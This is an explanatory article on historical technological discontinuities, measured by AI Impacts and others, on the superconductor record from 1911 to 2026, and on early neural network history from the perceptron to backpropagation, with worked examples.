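# Stalls and sudden breakthroughs in technology, and whether AI can speed up the next one in machine learning

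## How stalls and jumps are defined and measured

Many technologies improve exponentially, by roughly the same percentage every year for decades. Others hardly improve for years despite continued work, and then improve a great deal in a short time. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts (carries electricity without resistance) rose slowly for most of the twentieth century and then roughly tripled between 1986 and 1987. Neural networks, the programs behind most of today's artificial intelligence, went through long periods of little progress before their own rapid rise. The leading language models now share one basic design, the transformer, which dates from 2017. Researchers disagree about whether progress on such designs has stalled, and about how far AI systems could shorten a stall by doing some of the research themselves.

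### Stall, jump and discontinuity

A stall is a period in which a chosen measure of a technology improves little even though people keep working on the technology. A jump is an abrupt improvement that lies far above the earlier trend. A discontinuity is a jump measured by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrived at once. Counting in years comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), a study of historical trends by AI Impacts, a small research group on the future of AI.

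A lack of progress is a stall, rather than neglect, only if people keep working on the problem. Katja Grace points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that after the Egyptian pyramids, nobody built a taller structure for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. That gap is a stall only if builders were trying to beat the record, which is doubtful for most of the period. The transatlantic telegraph is harder to classify. The first cable worked for about a month in 1858, and the next working one came in 1866. Grace attributes most of the delay to a lack of support, so it probably reflects investors' caution more than engineering difficulty.

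All of these terms apply to a particular measure, so a technology can stall on one measure while it advances on another. Between 1903 and 1976, the record speed of aircraft departed from its trend by more than ten years' worth of progress only once, by 19 years in 1956. The record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped by more than three centuries' worth of progress in 1919, with the first non-stop flight. Aeroplanes had already been getting faster, but their speed did not affect the Atlantic record until their range reached about 1,600 miles. Similarly, the 1858 cable was far faster than any ship for a short message, carrying 98 words in 16 hours, but Grace estimates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by sea.

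### How to calculate a discontinuity

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how its researchers measured jumps. They collected about ninety suggested cases of abrupt progress, looked for a measure with usable historical data, and recorded the best value anyone had reached at each date. For each new record, they decided what the earlier trend had been, normally choosing between a linear trend, which adds the same amount each year, and an exponential one, which multiplies by the same factor each year. They calculated the trend's rate as the average between the first and last points of the stretch they judged relevant, and they required at least two earlier points.

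For a linear trend that rises by r units a year, the calculation is:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) / r − years since the last value

For an exponential trend that doubles every T years, it becomes:

discontinuity = T × log₂(new value / last value) − years since the last value

Suppose the best battery on the market stored 100 units of energy in 2000 and 200 in 2010, and a new one stores 1,600 in 2015. If the earlier trend was linear, capacity grew by 10 units a year. The gain of 1,400 units is then 140 years of progress made in five years, so the discontinuity is 135 years. If the trend was exponential, capacity doubled every ten years. Going from 200 to 1,600 takes three doublings, or 30 years, so the discontinuity is 25 years. Both trends fit the two earlier data points perfectly, so those points can't show which answer is right.

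AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It also labels a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judged that the new data point clearly broke with a well-formed trend. It does not apply this label to a large figure calculated from sparse or noisy data.

Under this formula, a technology can stall for decades and then leap without producing a discontinuity, as long as the leap only brings it back to its earlier trend. If the battery record had stayed at 200 until 2040 and then risen to 500, the rise would equal thirty years of progress on the linear trend after a thirty-year wait, so the discontinuity would be zero.

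### The example of explosives

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a very large discontinuity. An explosive's relative effectiveness factor is the number of kilograms of TNT that release as much energy as one kilogram of it. Gunpowder, from around the year 800, had a factor of about 0.5. According to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015), nobody had yet made an explosive twice as effective as TNT in 1940. By 1945, nuclear weapons had a factor of about 4,500.

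In rounded numbers, chemical explosives went from 0.5 to 2 in about 1,100 years, which is two doublings, or one every 550 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes slightly more than eleven doublings, and eleven doublings at that rate take 6,050 years. Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, accordingly gave a figure of about 6,000 years. Chemical explosives had actually improved by a little less than two doublings, which makes each doubling slower and the jump longer, and AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* now puts it at about 7,000 years. That figure still modestly understates the change, because the estimate counts the whole mass of the bomb but only the explosive material of conventional weapons.

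A linear trend gives a much larger figure. If explosives gained 1.5 points in 1,100 years, a gain of almost 4,500 points would take about 3.3 million years at that rate. The jump is enormous whichever trend is used, and AI Impacts still gets more than three thousand years from an exponential that leaves out the gunpowder point. But the number of years depends so heavily on the trend that "7,000 years" is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate.

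In other cases, the size of the jump depends more on which past trend it is measured against. The SS *Great Eastern*, a passenger steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend for large warships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for all ships. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a hyperbolic curve that would have reached infinite size by the late 1860s. The ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

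### What AI Impacts found

The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. They found at least one discontinuity of ten years or more in 20 of the trends, and at least one of a hundred years or more in 15. In all, they counted 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, which came from 63 separate events. Ten of those events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust.

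| Event | Year | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German long-range cannon | 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
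| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, New York | 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per kilogram of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

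Four of the ten concern speed across the Atlantic. A vehicle or cable that gets only most of the way across does not count, so progress that builds up before a full crossing is possible appears all at once.

Several celebrated inventions are missing from the list. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling fast. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 may have caused a discontinuity of 10 to 25 years, but the data are doubtful. Neither of the two AI trends contained a discontinuity of ten years or more. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, and the other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that a neural network won in 2012. For the contest, the researchers had only two years of earlier results for comparison.

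AI Impacts chose trends because somebody suspected a jump in them, so its figures do not show how often technologies in general jump. It offers them as a loose upper bound on the frequency in similar trends. The figures could also be too low, because the researchers followed certain trends for only a short part of their history and may have missed jumps. The data are also patchy. Grace expected more work to change many details, though she would have been surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

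Grace counted 15 trends, out of the 38, in which the rate of progress changed sharply. In 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She described this as a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds up, a jump is often the start of a period of faster progress.

### A count without the selection

In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to estimate how common jumps are by examining 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, which was presumably not compiled with jumps in mind. He read about each one, mostly in its Wikipedia entry, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably did not. He counted big discontinuities in 12 of the 50 technologies (24 per cent), including printing, aviation and radar.

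To compare this with AI Impacts' stricter standard, Sempere assumed that a third of his 12 would turn out large and robust on closer study, which leaves 4 out of 50, or 8 per cent. He also estimated that the first big discontinuity took 88 years to arrive on average, leaving out printing and counting from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later. That is roughly a 1 per cent chance per year for a technology that has one at all. For AI, he raised the estimate to a 30 per cent chance of a large and robust discontinuity, and said he had no principled method for the adjustment.

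The count is broad but imprecise. In *Added techprior database*, the file behind it, Sempere (2020) explains the entry for aviation by calling the Wright brothers "more analytical and capable than any before them", which is a judgement about people and involves no trend line. He conceded that somebody with his interests might see too many jumps. A researcher from AI Impacts replied under the post that the two projects had eight technologies in common, of which Sempere had rated seven as plausibly big. AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three, all large and robust. That is near the one third that Sempere had assumed, though eight cases are very few. The same researcher raised the harder problem that an entry such as "robotics" covers many technologies, and a broad enough category will contain a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare.

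AI Impacts found a large, robust discontinuity in 32 per cent of its trends. That share is higher than Sempere's 8 per cent, as one would expect given how each project chose its cases. Both figures suggest that large jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare.

### The dispute over the choice of measure

AI Impacts also compared explosives by energy per dollar. In 2014 prices, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. The same energy from an early nuclear weapon cost about $16,800 counting only the cost of making another bomb, or about $111,000 with the cost of the whole wartime programme spread over the first nine bombs. The price data are thin, but they show no improvement in energy per dollar, whereas energy per kilogram jumped by 7,000 years' worth of progress.

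Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, tentatively concluded from this that progress on the measures people care about most will be smooth if many small improvements exist, because people search hard for them and find them one by one. She noted that her own example was complicated by delivery. One aircraft could now do the work of a large fleet, so the cost of delivering an explosion may well have fallen abruptly even though the cost of producing it did not.

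Critics of attempts to measure stalls and jumps object that one can always find a measure afterwards on which progress looks smooth. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises a long debate on this point between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers on AI risk. Christiano expects AI to transform the economy gradually and points to the smooth history of most technologies. Yudkowsky answers that such histories look gradual in retrospect, to people who already know what to plot. The summary gives the example of an imaginary AI whose intelligence triples every year on some hidden scale. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, while its later rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. The growth rate is constant, but no one living through the change would call it gradual. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten similarly objects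 that a straight line will always fit some measure, group or span of time.

Christiano replies that the relevant measure is not arbitrary. Developers work to make their products useful, so they would already have made any easy change that made a product ten times better. He grants that features nobody is trying to improve change abruptly all the time. AI Impacts' data tend to support him. The 16 trends about a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, against 0.7 for the other 22. But the researchers had few measures of overall value, and those were the hardest to reconstruct, so they are more likely to have missed jumps in them.

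The objection is strongest against anyone who picks the measure after seeing the result. It applies to claims of jumps as well as claims of smooth progress, since a determined search will also turn up a measure with a jump in it. It is much weaker when the measure is chosen beforehand and for a reason. Even then, Yudkowsky's underlying worry remains, because a smooth curve in a well-chosen technical measure does not guarantee smooth consequences.

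### Machine-learning terms

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. These numbers are the network's parameters, and large language models have billions of them. Training sets the parameters. A program runs examples through the network, calculates how far the outputs are from the desired ones, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats these steps many times.

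Loss measures a language model's error. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of 1.39, and one half gives 0.69. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Losses of 1.39 and 0.69 correspond to perplexities of 4 and 2, as if the model were choosing between four or two equally likely tokens.

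Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For most language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as compute, data or the number of parameters grows.

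Developers can improve a model through its architecture, its data or its training method. The architecture is the set of computations the network performs and how they are connected. The data are the examples it learns from. The training method covers the loss that the program minimises and the rule it uses to adjust the parameters. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reads a text one step at a time, while the transformer relates all positions in the text to one another. If a developer trains both on the same text with the same method, any difference in loss at equal compute is due to architecture. An architectural advance here means a new architecture with a gain comparable in size to the transformer's gain over the LSTM.

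Researchers measure the improvement from a new machine learning method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the method cuts the training compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old design needs 10²¹ FLOP to reach a given loss and a new one needs a quarter of that, the gain is four.

As with bombs, whether a language model counts as a jump depends on the measure. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere suggested that GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was perhaps a discontinuity. It looks like one in parameter count, since it had 175 billion parameters and the largest earlier language model, which Microsoft had introduced only months before, had 17 billion. Readers of the post objected that GPT-3's loss was about what the existing scaling law predicted, so OpenAI had just spent more to move further along a known trend. Another reader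 thought that GPT-3 might still have jumped in some particular ability, such as writing code, though he doubted it.

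## The superconductor record, 1973 to today

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance and expels magnetic fields, but only below its critical temperature. Physicists give this temperature in kelvin (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius but start at absolute zero, so 0 °C is 273 K. The critical temperature determines which coolants can keep the material superconducting. Liquid helium boils at about 4 K, liquid hydrogen at 20 K, and liquid nitrogen, which is much cheaper than helium, at 77 K.

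In *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026) trace the record at ordinary pressure from 1911 to their own result. The version below adds four intermediate steps.

| Year | Material | Critical temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Mercury | 4.2 K |
| 1941 | Niobium nitride | 16 K |
| 1954 | Niobium–tin | 18 K |
| 1967 | Niobium–aluminium–germanium | about 21 K |
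| 1973 | Niobium–germanium | 23.2 K |
| 1986 | Barium–lanthanum–copper oxide | 35 K |
| 1987 | Yttrium–barium–copper oxide | 93 K |
| 1993 | Mercury–barium–calcium–copper oxide | 133 K |
| 2026 | The same compound after a pressure treatment | 151 K |

The first 62 years added 19 K, and the next 13 added nothing.

### Why the search stayed with alloys

Physicists had no satisfactory theory of superconductivity until 1957, when John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published what is now called BCS theory. It explains how vibrations of the crystal lattice bind electrons into pairs. It gave little guidance on which materials to try, so experimenters relied on empirical rules. The best known came from Bernd Matthias, a physicist at Bell Labs who discovered hundreds of superconductors.

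His main rule, published in 1955, requires only the periodic table. The critical temperature of metals and alloys depends on the average number of valence electrons (the outer electrons that take part in bonding) per atom. It peaks near five and seven and dips at six. In the memoir *Bernd Theodor Matthias* (1996), his colleagues Theodore Geballe and John Hulm give the example of titanium, which has four valence electrons. Adding niobium, which has five, should raise the critical temperature, and adding molybdenum, which has six, should raise it twice as fast. Later measurements put the peaks at 4.7 and 6.9. The record holder of 1973 has three niobium atoms for every germanium atom, which gives an average of 4.75.

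Matthias also favoured crystals with cubic symmetry. In *The search for high-temperature superconductors* (1971), he called 25 to 30 K a realistic hope and dismissed room-temperature superconductivity as science fiction. He added that all progress above 12 K had come from three laboratories: Bell Labs, Los Alamos and the University of California in La Jolla. According to Geballe and Hulm, Matthias led research programmes at all three during the 1970s, so his methods had a large influence on the search.

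Theoretical estimates also suggested a low ceiling. In 1968, William McMillan of Bell Labs extended BCS theory and estimated the highest possible critical temperatures for four families of materials: 9.2 K for lead, 22 K for niobium, 28 K for niobium–tin and 40 K for vanadium–silicon. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* repeats the common account that theory set a general limit of about 30 K. Zheng and Zheng (2020), in *Notes on superconducting hydrides*, object that McMillan gave no general limit, only figures for those four families. A later analysis of the theory found that it sets no fixed ceiling.

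Experience with the alloys was discouraging even without a theoretical limit. Matthias had hoped that niobium–silicon would superconduct at a higher temperature than any known material if somebody could make it with the right crystal structure. But Alex Braginski of Westinghouse recalled in *Superconductivity seen above the boiling point of nitrogen* (Physics Today, April 1987) that nobody could make a stable version with a critical temperature above 18 K. He and his colleagues then became quite sure that this family of alloys could not go much higher.

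A few researchers did study oxides. Matthias and his students found superconductivity in tungsten oxides in 1964, although these broke his rule about cubic crystals. In 1973, his student David Johnston discovered a lithium–titanium oxide that superconducts at up to 13.7 K. Two years later, Arthur Sleight of DuPont found a barium–lead–bismuth oxide that reaches 13 K. Both temperatures were surprisingly high for materials with so few mobile electrons. Researchers in the United States and Japan tried to improve Sleight's compound by changing the ratio of lead to bismuth, but it turned into an insulator.

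### The discovery of 1986

Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller worked at IBM's research laboratory near Zurich, where physicists had studied insulating oxides for more than twenty years. In their Nobel lecture, *Perovskite-type oxides* (1987), they say that neither of them had been directly involved in raising the record. To researchers with their background, the lack of progress since 1973 was a reason to abandon the alloys.

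They also had a hypothesis about what to try instead. In BCS theory, a stronger interaction between the electrons and the lattice raises the critical temperature. Some metal ions, including certain forms of nickel and copper, distort the cage of oxygen atoms around them, which physicists call the Jahn–Teller effect. An electron moving through such a crystal might drag the distortion along, making the interaction very strong. Too strong an interaction would trap the electrons and produce an insulator, so Bednorz and Müller looked for oxides that came close to that point but still conducted.

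They began in 1983 with lanthanum–nickel oxide. They replaced some of the nickel with aluminium, then some of the lanthanum with yttrium, and found no superconductivity. Replacing some of the nickel with copper did not help either. For much of this time, Bednorz had to use another group's equipment late in the evening. By 1985, the two men were wondering whether the material they were looking for existed.

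Late that year, Bednorz read an article by the French scientists Claude Michel, L. Er-Rakho and Bernard Raveau about an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper. They were studying such compounds as possible catalysts and had measured the oxide's conductivity down to −100 °C. (Physics Today gives 77 K, which is still too warm to have revealed superconductivity.) Bednorz made his own samples within a day. A visit from IBM's director of research and a long holiday then delayed the measurement until mid-January 1986, when he saw the resistance suddenly drop by half at 11 K. Within two weeks, he and Müller had raised the temperature at which the drop began to 35 K by changing the composition and heat treatment.

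Luck played a part. The compound in the French article does not superconduct, but Bednorz used a different method to prepare it and got a mixture containing a layered compound that does.

Many earlier claims of high critical temperatures had proved impossible to reproduce, so Bednorz and Müller published cautiously. They submitted their paper, "Possible High Tc Superconductivity in the Ba-La-Cu-O System", in April 1986, and it appeared in September. The resistance reached zero only at around 10 K (Europhysics News, 1988). A larger measuring current made the resistance start to drop at a lower temperature, as expected of a superconductor, but they did not yet have the equipment to test whether the material expelled a magnetic field. Their new magnetometer was ready that September, and they used it to confirm that the material did.

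### From 35 K to 93 K

The first audiences were sceptical until late November, when Shoji Tanaka's group in Tokyo confirmed the result. Paul Chu's group in Houston confirmed it soon after. By the end of December, groups in Tokyo, in Beijing and at Bell Labs had independently replaced barium with strontium and reached about 40 K. Chu's group saw superconductivity begin at 52 K in a compressed sample.

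On 16 February 1987, Chu and colleagues in Houston and Alabama announced a material with a critical temperature above 90 K, well above the boiling point of nitrogen. They had replaced lanthanum with yttrium, a smaller atom, but on a patent attorney's advice they kept the composition secret until their papers appeared on 2 March. Other groups hardly needed the papers to find similar materials. Researchers at Bellcore, an American telephone research company, had made yttrium–barium–copper oxides on 3 January but had not measured their resistance. After a Chinese newspaper reported a similar material, they tested their five samples on 25 February and found superconductivity at 91 K in two of them. By mid-March, researchers had also replaced the yttrium with each of eleven other elements and still found critical temperatures above 90 K.

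AI Impacts treated the earlier record as a straight line that rose by 0.41 K a year. At that rate, going from 35 to 93 K would have taken about 141 years. The yttrium compound did it one year after the previous record, which makes it a discontinuity of 140 years. The first copper oxide had already produced a discontinuity of 26 years, and a bismuth compound with a critical temperature of 105 K added another of 10 years. From 1987, the record rose by 5.7 K a year, about fourteen times the old rate. A jump's size is a poor guide to its difficulty, since the yttrium compound was a variation on a material that Bednorz and Müller had already found.

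### The second stall and the record of 2026

The record at ordinary pressure reached 133 K in 1993 and then stood for more than thirty years. The same mercury compound reached 164 K in 1994, but only at 31 gigapascals, roughly 300,000 times atmospheric pressure. In 2019, researchers reported superconductivity at up to 260 K (−13 °C) in a lanthanum hydride, a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen, at 190 gigapascals. The field therefore stalled after 1993 only if materials under high pressure are excluded. It did stall for most uses, since cables and magnets need a material that works at ordinary pressure.

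Deng and colleagues, a team that includes Chu, tried to keep the benefit of pressure after removing it. They squeezed crystals of the mercury compound, each about a tenth of a millimetre across, between two diamonds, cooled the crystals to 4.2 K and quickly released the pressure. Part of the high-pressure state survived, and the critical temperature was between 147 and 151 K. When they released the pressure at 77 K instead, it was only 139 K. These figures are the temperatures at which the resistance starts to fall steeply, not those at which it reaches zero.

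The state is fragile. It lasted at least three days at 77 K, but warming one sample to room temperature lowered its critical temperature from 147 to 143 K. Another measurement, on a sample taken out of the press, gave about 140 K. The team suspects that strain or defects in the crystal preserve the state but has not worked out the details. One sample showed signs of superconductivity at 172 K, but the team could not reproduce the result. Cold Facts' *Scientists break 30 year superconductivity record at normal pressure* (2026) still listed 151 K as the record in June 2026. The record is an advance in the laboratory, but the material is not yet stable enough for practical use. The gain of 18 K over 33 years averages 0.55 K a year, close to the rate before 1986.

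### Searches with machine learning

Machine-learning searches have found new superconductors, but none confirmed to raise the record critical temperature. In *The Lattice*, thesynthesisai reports that physicists from four universities used machine learning to discover two compounds of ruthenium, boron and either yttrium or lutetium. Their paper appeared in *Physical Review Research* in June 2026. Both compounds superconduct only below 1 K, so the result is evidence that the method can find superconductors, but it provides little evidence about whether the method can find ones that work at higher temperatures.

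Other researchers use machine learning to work out where to look. *What is the maximum critical temperature of conventional superconductors at ambient pressure?* (Gao, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2025) combined it with quantum-mechanical calculations to estimate how high the record could go. Such calculations have become much better at predicting superconductors, but chemists cannot make most of the predicted materials. The calculations also concern conventional superconductors, in which lattice vibrations pair the electrons. The copper oxides probably work differently, and physicists have no agreed theory of them. A program that ranks candidates by the conventional theory could therefore miss another class as unexpected as the copper oxides were.

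### Would more researchers have ended the first stall sooner?

More people testing niobium alloys by Matthias's rules would probably have gained little. In 1971, Matthias himself expected that adding further elements to the best alloy of the time would raise its critical temperature by no more than a degree or two. A different alloy did raise the record by about two degrees by 1973, but then the record stalled. Better alloys may still have been possible. Zheng and Zheng predict a critical temperature of about 44 K for a mixture of beryllium and lead, though this figure is calculated, not measured.

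A broader search might have succeeded earlier. Bednorz and Müller mention in a note to their lecture that chemists in Bordeaux had worked on layered copper oxides in 1973, and a Soviet group in 1979, so close relatives of the new superconductors existed up to thirteen years before the discovery. The compounds were also easy to make, as the quick confirmations show. The main obstacle seems to have been deciding which materials to cool and measure. Whether more chemists and physicists would have chosen the right ones is conjecture, because there were many oxides to test and a slightly different recipe could produce a compound that did not superconduct.

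Bussmann-Holder and Müller (2010) argue in *The route to high temperature superconductivity in transition metal oxides* that the discovery required an intimate knowledge of perovskites, the family of crystals that the Zurich laboratory had studied for decades. Müller was not a neutral judge of this, but his expertise did lead him to consider copper. His reason may have been partly mistaken, since physicists still disagree about whether the distortions he was looking for explain superconductivity in these materials.

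The effect of extra researchers after 1986 is better documented. According to the Nobel Prize press release, hundreds of laboratories were soon working on similar materials, and the record rose from 35 to 93 K in about a year. Yet this much larger field took more than thirty years to improve on 133 K at ordinary pressure. The extra work raised the record quickly while the copper oxides were new, but much more slowly once researchers had found the best of them.

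## Neural networks from the perceptron to AlexNet, 1958 to 2012

Neural networks took longer to succeed than the copper oxide superconductors because more was missing. Chemists could have made the copper oxides years before anybody found that they superconduct when cooled, but neural network researchers lacked a good way to train networks with several layers until the 1980s, and the computing power and data to make the most of them until about 2010.

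### Rosenblatt's perceptron

In 1958, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a machine that learns from examples to sort images into classes. His first version, the Mark I, had 400 light sensors, 512 "association units" and 8 output units. Each association unit received signals from up to 40 sensors through fixed connections. Only the connections from the association units to the outputs had adjustable weights. When the machine gave a wrong answer, a learning rule changed these weights to favour the right answer. Rosenblatt showed that if some set of weights classifies every example correctly, the rule will find such a set after a finite number of corrections.

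The *New York Times* called the perceptron the embryo of a computer that would one day walk, talk and be conscious, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) shows that Rosenblatt's own papers were more careful. Rosenblatt wrote that the machine compared images by how much they overlapped. After learning to recognise a square on the left of the grid, it could not recognise one on the right.

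### What a single layer cannot compute

The simplest case that shows the perceptron's limits is a single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. If both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the unit computes "and", because the sum exceeds the threshold only when both inputs are 1.

The exclusive-or function (XOR) is 1 when exactly one input is 1. To compute it, the unit would have to meet four conditions:

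- For inputs 0 and 0, the output must be 0, so θ ≥ 0.
- For inputs 1 and 0, the output must be 1, so w₁ > θ.
- For inputs 0 and 1, the output must be 1, so w₂ > θ.
- For inputs 1 and 1, the output must be 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no weights can work.

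Adding one hidden unit, which sits between the inputs and the output, solves the problem. This unit fires only when both inputs are active, and it then subtracts 2 from the sum at the output unit.

| x₁ | x₂ | Hidden unit (threshold 1.5) | Sum at the output unit | Output (threshold 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

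Researchers knew the limits of single-layer networks by 1961, when J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate them in a review. He noted that a network with several layers can compute any logical function, but that nobody had a general rule for training the layers in between. A training example gives the correct value for the output unit but not for the hidden units in those layers.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

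In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights. Such a machine can compute XOR if one of its association units receives both inputs. Minsky and Papert asked what it can compute on a large grid when each association unit receives only a few inputs.

They proved that a perceptron can determine parity (whether the number of active sensors is odd or even) only if at least one association unit receives signals from every sensor. On the Mark I's grid, that unit would need 400 connections instead of 40. They also proved that the number of connections some units need to tell whether a figure is in one piece grows without limit as the grid gets larger. On a 100 by 100 grid, some units would need many hundreds.

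Another of their proofs extends the XOR argument to a whole image, with association units that each receive input from only a small area. Suppose a long figure is in two pieces, and changing either end joins them, but changing both ends leaves the figure in two pieces. If no unit receives input from both ends, each change adds a fixed amount to the sum at the output unit. To classify the joined figures correctly, each amount must be enough on its own to lift the sum over the threshold. Both changes together lift it even further, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the last figure as being in one piece.

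Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about networks with several layers of adjustable weights. They offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to such networks was "sterile". They called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important problem, and allowed that somebody might find a powerful learning theorem. In a later online comment under his name, Minsky insisted that backpropagation, the training method that later became standard, refutes none of the book's theorems. This is correct, because the theorems concern which patterns a given kind of network can recognise, however its weights are set.

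David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied to Minsky and Papert in 1970 that people also cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. He also objected that they had treated the perceptron as a finished machine when it was only a first step.

### Did the book stop the field?

Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, found that two of the three main American groups had given up on neural networks about three years before *Perceptrons* appeared. The book is still commonly said to have ended research in the field for more than a decade.

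Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had tried to train networks with more than one adjustable layer. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Around 1965, he moved to adaptive antennas and filters, where the group's single-layer learning rule worked very well. Engineers later used the same rule in modems and to cancel echoes on telephone lines. The group at the Stanford Research Institute also failed to train a second layer. As its money ran out around 1966, it turned to symbolic AI, in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols, and began building a robot called Shakey.

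Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons until his death in 1971, but with less and less money. His main sponsor, the Office of Naval Research, could offer about $40,000 or $50,000 at a time, while the Pentagon's research agency ARPA gave hundreds of thousands or even millions to other AI projects. Marvin Denicoff of the naval office said that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out.

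The book probably prolonged the decline but didn't start it. Minsky had argued against perceptrons since the late 1950s and had consulted for the Stanford Research Institute, so his objections had influenced the field before he published the proofs. In 1981, he said that the book had stopped papers on perceptrons, partly because it had left no easy problems for students.

Olazaran attributes the outcome largely to a struggle over allies and funding, partly because his method treats technical superiority as something a controversy decides, never as the reason one side wins. His interviews support a technical explanation at least as well, because Widrow's group and the Stanford Research Institute both abandoned the work after failing to solve the same training problem. Neural network research in the 1970s was also more neglected than stalled, since so few people were still working on it.

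### Backpropagation

Backpropagation made it possible to train hidden units by calculating how much each weight contributes to the error. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made the method famous. It requires units whose output changes smoothly. A small change in a weight usually leaves the output of an all-or-nothing unit unchanged, so there is no sign that the change would help. A common smooth alternative is y = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the weighted sum of the unit's inputs and y is its output. The slope of this curve is y(1 − y).

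Suppose an output unit gives 0.8 and should give 0. It receives a signal of 0.5 from a hidden unit through a weight of 2. One round of training then works as follows:

1. The program runs the example through the network, layer by layer, and records every unit's output.
2. It calculates the error, which is half the squared difference between the actual and desired outputs. A small rise in the output raises the error 0.8 times as much.
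3. It multiplies 0.8 by the slope of the curve, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The result, 0.128, is the effect on the error of a small rise in the output unit's weighted sum.
4. It multiplies 0.128 by the hidden unit's signal of 0.5. The result, 0.064, is the effect of a small rise in the weight.
5. It multiplies 0.128 by the weight of 2. The result, 0.256, is the effect of a small rise in the hidden unit's output. If a hidden unit feeds several units, the program adds up its effects through all of them.
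6. It treats 0.256 as it treated 0.8 in step 3 and continues backwards to the first layer.
7. It changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1, the weight of 2 falls by 0.0064.

In one experiment, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. The network had to name a relative from a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt". After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts, it also got the other four right. The inputs didn't specify nationality or generation, but one hidden unit came to represent whether a person was English or Italian, and another came to represent the person's generation.

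Backpropagation has no guarantee like the one Rosenblatt had for a single layer. It can stop at a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the error even though much better weights exist elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues reported that this rarely caused trouble in practice, especially if they added a few more connections than the task required.

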